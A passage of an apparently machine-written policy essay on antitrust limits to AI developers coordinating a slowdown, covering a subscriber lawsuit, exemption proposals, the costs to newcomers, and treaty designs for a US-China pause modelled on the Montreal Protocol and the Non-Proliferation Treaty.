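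EU law is somewhat more open to weighing other benefits. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". But it allows an agreement that brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. In 2021, however, it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. No case has yet tested how the Commission would treat a pacing agreement among AI developers.

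### Four kinds of cooperation

American courts have not ruled on any of these arrangements between AI developers, so the assessments below are predictions from general principles.

| Arrangement | What competition it could reduce | Likely treatment | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Little, if each company decides alone what to do with the results | Rule of reason | Low |
| Sharing incident reports | Rivalry over new models, if reports reveal plans | Rule of reason | Low for technical details |
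| Common condition for release | Timing and design of products | Probably rule of reason | Moderate, higher if members judge one another |
| Joint limit on training compute | Speed of improvement | Possibly illegal in itself | High |

Shared test methods resemble the technical standards that many industries write together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research by its effects. If the participants notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. The act would not cover an agreement on what to release or when.

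For incident reports, the closest model is a statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2014. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies said properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have told rivals which software flaws its agents used and how the agents communicated without disclosing when its next model was due.

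Sharing more than that can lead to a lawsuit even without an explicit deal. In July, a federal appeals court revived a case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City that allegedly fed current, non-public data into the same pricing software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). AI developers that exchanged results from unreleased models could face a similar claim. They could reduce the risk by sending reports to a neutral body that removes commercial details before passing them on.

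Developers might share a condition for release, such as having an outside tester first check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They could still compete to pass the test sooner, and each could decide for itself to adopt a published standard. The legal risk grows if the members vote on whether a rival has passed, or persuade cloud providers to refuse service to companies that have not adopted the condition, because a court might treat that conduct as a boycott.

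A joint limit on training compute is the hardest agreement to defend under antitrust law, because it directly restricts how fast each company can improve its product. Members could argue that they need the limit to make joint safety research work, but a plaintiff would reply that they can fund that research without it. If Gan is right that rules on safety work alone leave most of the risk in place, the agreement that would reduce the risk most is also the one antitrust law is most likely to forbid.

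### The subscribers' lawsuit

A case about AI pacing is already before a federal court in California. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter from AI employees as a sign that coordination began earlier.

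CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a position close to the rule from 1978. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

The plaintiffs will first have to prove that there was an agreement. Public support for an essay may only show that several executives hold the same opinion, and the companies released new models that autumn. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something. According to Legal 500, another judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers to AI services would likewise need evidence about the models that companies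 would have built without an agreement.

The possible damages are large enough to worry any board. If 50 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a slowdown cost them 5% of that value, they would lose $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. It is unclear whether the court has made any significant ruling since September.

The case also discourages the public statements that might help companies trust one another, because a lawyer who has read the complaint will advise against making them.

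### Whether developers need an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The request seems to have grown by 7 October, when Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

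OpenAI said in September that it did not need a waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, pointed to airlines, which have long cooperated on safety (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). But the talks appeared to concern safety measures, not a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The two companies may therefore disagree less about the law than about what they want to do together.

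Officials under both parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such a request because the companies were "asking for barriers to entry". He compared combining regulation with an exemption to digging a moat. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

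Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in November held a similar view, according to their anonymous answers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common answer was that an exemption is unnecessary but guidance would help, possibly through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge their plan. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all after the *Professional Engineers* decision. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors, so their answers do not measure opinion among antitrust lawyers generally. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust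 Debate*).

Guidance and review letters are probably enough for sharing tests and incident reports, but they are a poor basis for a joint compute limit. In a letter, the agency states only what it intends to do, so subscribers and state governments could still sue, although a court might find the agency's view persuasive. An agency that approved the limit because of its safety benefits would also be doing what the expert on the panel thought the 1978 decision forbids. Developers that want to coordinate their pace of development therefore need Congress to act, or at least an existing statute that allows it.

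Informal mediation by officials would not protect developers either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. On 3 December, the White House and six companies agreed on dates for audits and internal controls. Those dates carry little antitrust risk, but a compute limit agreed in the same talks would carry a great deal.

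Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general has to approve each agreement, which expires after five years unless the government renews it. The government used this power for medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020. It is uncertain whether the section would cover a slowdown in AI, since it is about preparing for threats to national defence, mainly by securing supplies.

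Companies can also lobby together for a law that makes everyone slow down. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid competitors from jointly asking for legislation, even if the legislation would hurt their rivals. Joint lobbying is therefore the legally safest way for the leading developers to seek a slowdown, but this legal protection also worries people who fear regulatory capture.

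### Whether the safety campaign is a ruse

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require. Karpf concludes that companies should not shape their own regulation, even with good intentions. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reports that some smaller technology companies also fear a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

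A rule can have sincere supporters and still harm competition. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two groups of supporters, Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers who gained when legal shops closed. A rule on AI could likewise have both sincere supporters and people who would profit from it, sometimes in the same company. The possibility of profit is a good reason to examine who would bear the burden of each provision, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

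On that test, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's draft bill would spare small developers and impose most of its costs on Anthropic and its largest rivals, which a company trying to crush start-ups would not propose. The White House Accord fits the critics' account better. Its signatories suggested that its measures might later become law. AI Central argues that this would let the signatories write rules they already meet, while developers of open models and mid-sized competitors would have to build the required structures from scratch.

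### The exemption in December 2026

As far as is known, Congress had not enacted any antitrust exemption for AI safety by 4 December. The most concrete proposal, a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would not authorise a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating that bill in early December, and it is unclear whether the exemption is still in it.

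The agencies have been slow to provide guidance. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were still working on it in July, and it is unclear whether they have finished. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors assess companies' internal compliance programmes (STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026)).

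### What newcomers stand to lose

Fixed costs weigh most on small companies. If meeting a common standard costs $15 million a year, that is about 11% of the $140 million rental cost of the earlier example run, but only 0.15% of a $10 billion research budget.

Waiting may cost a newcomer far more than the tests do. If a start-up has rented 29,000 chips at $2 an hour each and must pause for a 60-day review, it owes about $84 million for chips it may be unable to use. An incumbent can switch its chips to serving customers during the review. A newcomer could negotiate a more flexible rental contract, but would probably pay more for one.

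Rules on another digital industry did reduce entry. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied apps in Google's store before and after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. An app can cost very little to make, so rules would probably have a smaller effect on well-funded AI developers. The result still supports Ferguson's concern that rules written for good reasons can protect established companies.

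Incumbents can also use a standard against a particular rival. In the 1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a new device to shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. A vice-president of the leading manufacturer of such devices helped run the committee that interpreted an engineering society's safety code. He and colleagues arranged for the committee's chairman to issue a letter suggesting that Hydrolevel's design was unsafe, and the manufacturer's salespeople showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, but by then Hydrolevel had gone out of business. A committee of frontier developers could similarly harm a newcomer with an unusual training method, perhaps unintentionally, if the committee's tests fit only its members' models.

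The third disadvantage is that non-members are excluded from what members share. AI Central gives the example of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic-led group whose members exchange security information and have had exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, because attackers could use the same model. But if the leading developers share their best safeguards only with one another, newcomers will build less safe models, and the public will also be worse off.

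### Safeguards and what they cost

**Open membership** would let any developer join on published terms. It stops the leaders from choosing their competitors and lets newcomers use shared tests and incident reports. It can also make cheating harder to deter. In the earlier calculation for equal developers, with δ at 0.9, four or five members can rely on one another if they notice cheating within two periods, but six must notice it within one period. That is a poor reason to keep out a company that has already reached the frontier, because it would be racing with no obligations. A better precaution is to give new members basic safety information at once and the most sensitive details only after an outsider has checked their security.

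**Standards from a public body** would keep developers from judging their rivals. If Congress made the standards binding, companies that obeyed them would also be on much firmer legal ground than under a private agreement. The standards could be just as strict. But officials would move more slowly and depend on the leading companies for technical knowledge, so those companies might still write much of the standards. Newcomers and outside researchers would need seats on the advisory committees, and the body should publish its reasons for each requirement.

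**Expiry dates** stop a temporary precaution from becoming permanent protection, but they can also undermine the promise. Suppose four equal developers notice cheating after two periods, δ is 0.9, and the agreement ends after T more periods, with the same profits for everyone afterwards whether or not they cheated. Each keeps its promise only if:

1 − δ² ≤ (1 − δ^T) / 4

This holds only while at least 14 periods remain. If a period is three months, a five-year agreement becomes unreliable after a year and a half, and developers that foresee this may not trust it even that long. Members can avoid this by reviewing individual rules at fixed dates while the agreement itself continues, so a developer that cheats still has a future share to lose.

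Helping newcomers pay for testing removes a barrier to entry without weakening any safety requirement. A 0.2% levy on $50 billion of annual research spending by members would raise $100 million, enough to cover testing for six newcomers at $15 million each per year. A public body should hold the money, because evaluators who depended on the incumbents for funding would have a reason to be strict with the incumbents' rivals. The subsidy would not cover the cost of chips that sit idle during a review. To limit that cost, newcomers need a deadline for each review and the right to begin it before training ends.

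Lower standards for small companies would also make entry easier, but they would have the same weakness as a revenue exemption. The incumbents may resist even the safeguards that keep the standard intact, because a newcomer that can afford to comply will eventually compete with them for customers. If members accept the cost of safety but refuse to let a compliant newcomer compete, regulators have good reason to suspect a cartel.

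## Newcomers in other countries

American developers could agree on an open and lawful standard without being able to enforce it on a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris. A country can regulate the foreign models sold in its market, as the EU does, but a developer can avoid those rules by selling elsewhere. Only a developer's own government can restrain it before it trains a model. Other countries therefore have to trust that government's promise as well as the developer's.

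Some governments could easily keep such a promise. Since August 2023, for example, China has required companies to register public chatbots before launch. The checks are mainly about content, but they show that the government can hold a product back when it wants to. But a government may want its own developers to catch up, and no higher authority can punish it for failing to restrain them. Rising powers then face the commitment problem that Fearon described for war. Other countries cannot enforce voluntary pledges, such as those that seventeen Chinese companies signed in 2024.

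### The China objection

Many opponents of an American slowdown argue that it is pointless without China. Advanced models can be dangerous whoever builds them, and Chinese developers are close behind and not bound by American rules. On this view, a slowdown would only let an authoritarian state build dangerous AI first.

Amodei accepts part of this objection. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he opposes a complete pause partly for that reason. But he treats the objection as a limit on how far to slow down. He proposes safety talks with China and continued controls on chip exports, because American developers with a larger lead can slow down more without being overtaken.

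Others doubt that China is racing at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to be first to reach superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task), and that some Americans may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, and a Chinese company that only wants to match American products would reach the same capabilities a few months later, whatever its government's ambitions.

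### How close Chinese developers are

Estimates put Chinese developers several months behind American ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

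Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains how both could be true. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the follower gets closer to a leader that has stopped. In the simplest version of the model:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

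The variable u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, and a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months. Gan derived the 80% from the AI Futures Project's figures, so it is not independent evidence that catching up takes a year.

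Chinese developers also have fewer chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them, although China is building its own supply chain. In a sample of AI supercomputers from March 2025, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%.

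The chip shortage has not kept Chinese models far from the frontier. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% of the threshold in the American state laws. In Gan's calibration, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, extends the catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion by guarding research secrets better extends it to 14.9. This result assumes that most of the follower's progress comes from the leader. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research, chip controls matter more.

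### Slowing down while a rival races

Gan also calculates what a leading country achieves by slowing down alone. The model uses the same 18-month takeoff and 75% risk as Gan's model of competing laboratories, and adds a foreign follower that never slows down. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from both countries' AI, for instance by defending against the other's, and the last column assumes that it can't.

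| Leader's policy | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on capabilities, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The China objection is mostly right in the last column, but it is wrong about pauses and steady slowdowns in the middle column, where they cut the risk by about half or more even though the rival keeps racing.

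The bottom two policies slow the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up. Restricting research to older models resembles Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. A rule of that kind could therefore backfire if a foreign rival is close behind and racing. The common rule that Gan calculated for competing laboratories sets such a slow pace that the foreign follower would overtake after about 14 months.

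If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27%, hardly lower than when the leader pauses alone. But a leader that pauses alone has to restart after a year or lose its lead, while a joint pause can continue. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger.

### Three treaty designs

A joint pause would need a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow development to continue unless tests found an unacceptable risk. MIRI's draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario described in Gan's paper, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, then pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

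| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above a level set by government safety institutes | Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned; from 10^22 it needs approval | Models match top human experts |
| Inspection | Institutes test models during training; inspectors may visit data centres | American and Chinese inspectors on site; monitoring of all but small groups of chips | Inspectors count chips and audit data centres; training only in audited clusters |
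| Sanction | Each state pauses its own developers | Economic sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | In Gan's model, the other country restarts |
| Inducement to join | Trade and shared benefits, still to be negotiated | Access to chips under supervision, and security | In Gan's model, lower risk and lower development costs |

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies most on the newcomer's own government. Scholefield and colleagues note that an AI safety institute may be able to test in depth only the models built in its own country, because the work requires security clearance, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. A government that wanted its developer to catch up could approve a model that a foreign institute would have rejected, and the proposal names no penalty for doing so. The treaty's advantage is that a state can join late on the same terms as everyone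 else.

Scholefield and colleagues point to an earlier proposal by Trager and others for putting pressure on states outside an agreement. An international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both took part, few countries could afford the trade they would lose by staying out.

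MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, relies least on trust in governments. It would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for every training run between the two thresholds. Members would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Using the earlier example's figures, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 290 H100s for 100 days and costs about $1.4 million, so the ban would affect many companies far from the frontier.

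States that stayed out of MIRI's draft agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could buy chips easily, but would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy the equipment, as a precaution against a state that joins, builds chip factories and then withdraws. The draft's last resort, disrupting another country's project, could start a war if that country was well armed.

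Plan A, as Gan describes it, concerns only two countries, and its pause is meant to last five years. But Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

### How long a verified pause could last

A pause between two countries may not last five years, even without a third country. In Gan's model, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race. If one country secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors find the cheating in time, the rival resumes development and both get 1.0.

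Inspectors find cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the rival has w months to respond before it is too late. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when this chance reaches about 32%, which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

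Meanwhile, the catch-up time w shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that starts cheating later therefore needs less time to reach the leader's level. The catch-up time is 12 months at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. It falls below 6.9 in month 19, and after that the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Gan calls this the agreement's clock. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, so comparing only the models would not reveal the change.

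| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The rival needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, not 13% | 2.5 |

The last row may be closer to reality. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so a follower at 42% of the leader's speed has about 18% of its compute. In the 2025 sample, China had a fifth as much compute as the United States. The comparison is rough, because the sample was incomplete and neither country uses all its compute for frontier research. But it suggests that 19 months is optimistic, and that a pause becomes harder to sustain as China acquires more chips.

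Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. If the model uses the scenario's own risks, which are much higher, the pause can hold only between months 6 and 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would stay paused even if it caught the follower cheating, and the follower would know this. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would still let 68% of secret attempts succeed, which governments might not accept. However, the model leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier.

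Newcomers in other countries get closer to being able to build frontier AI only because computing power keeps growing. MIRI's draft agreement would let its governing council cap annual production of AI chips, which would slow their progress or, if the cap were strict enough, stop it.

### What worked for the ozone layer

Other countries also have to join, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that brought them in. It limited ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans.

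The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals could take effect only once at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country was bound until enough others were. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members and, later, stop selling to them. The more countries joined, the more trade an outsider lost. Non-members that could show they were complying anyway were exempt from these bans.

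The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. From 1990, a fund paid their additional costs of complying. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

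An AI treaty could copy the minimum participation rule, but not the two-thirds share. In the 2025 sample, the United States alone had 75% of the computing power, and all countries except China together had 85%. To ensure that it couldn't take effect without China, the treaty would need to set a threshold above 85% or name China as a required member.

An AI treaty could limit trade in chips instead of chemicals, since most countries have to import chips. The limits would work less well against China, which is developing its own chips, and they would not stop a country from downloading an open model.

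The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay its controls on ozone-depleting chemicals by ten years. That delay is the hardest part to copy in an AI treaty, because a poor country that kept using the chemicals did only a little extra damage to the ozone layer, while a single developer that built an uncontrollable AI during such a delay could harm everyone. A treaty could safely give poorer states extra time for paperwork and pay for their inspectors, but it could not safely exempt them from the limit on dangerous training.

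The chemical companies also had less reason to cheat because they could sell substitutes, whereas an AI developer has no harmless substitute for a more capable model. Atmospheric measurements could reveal cheating on the protocol, but they can't reveal secret training. In 2018, scientists reported rising emissions of a banned chemical and later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

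### A permanent disadvantage for late arrivals

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allowed the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep theirs and required all other members to promise never to acquire any. In return, the others received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament in good faith. The treaty now has 191 parties, and most of them have kept their commitments.

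The countries that most wanted a weapon did not accept these terms. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Indian governments called the division unfair. In 2008 nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India anyway, which suggested that a country could refuse to join and still get the benefits. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

A pause in AI could create a similar division. MIRI's ban on large training runs applies to the United States and China too, but their companies could keep using the models they already have. A country that joined later could not train anything comparable, even a model like DeepSeek's V3. It would also have no veto, since only the United States and China start with one. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty avoids much of this by letting any state's developers cross the threshold if they pass the tests.

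In Gan's model, unequal terms weaken a pause. The example assumes that each country could expect half of the eventual control over advanced AI in an open race. If the leader could expect 60%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the pause could hold only until month 3. A treaty that let the follower close part of the gap might therefore last longer than one that froze the gap, if the leader would accept such a treaty.

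An agreement limiting AI would in some ways be harder to reach and enforce than the nuclear treaty. Countries such as Japan and Germany agreed not to build nuclear weapons and still became rich, partly because the United States protected them, but giving up the best AI could hold back a country's whole economy. Theft is also harder to detect, because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything, while inspectors can count and weigh uranium. However, cloud computing gives the leading countries an option that the nuclear treaty's members never had. They could offer late arrivals supervised use of their best models, which would share much of the economic benefit without giving those countries the ability to build something more dangerous.

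### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the two governments are at a much earlier stage. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel. In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it had happened by 4 December.

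As far as is known, neither the channel nor the dialogue commits either government to limit training, test models, admit inspectors or restrain its own developers. A working channel could still be useful. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into Chinese systems, a quick explanation from the US government might keep the Chinese government from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

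*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests, as a modest next step, that both governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. It argues that this would prepare the way for mutual verification and help each side see whether the other was close to a catastrophically dangerous system. The list of data centres would be easier to check. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, about a third of the number in the earlier example run. Reports about internal models would be much harder to confirm, because even METR, working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, could give only a wide range for how fast Anthropic's models were improving.
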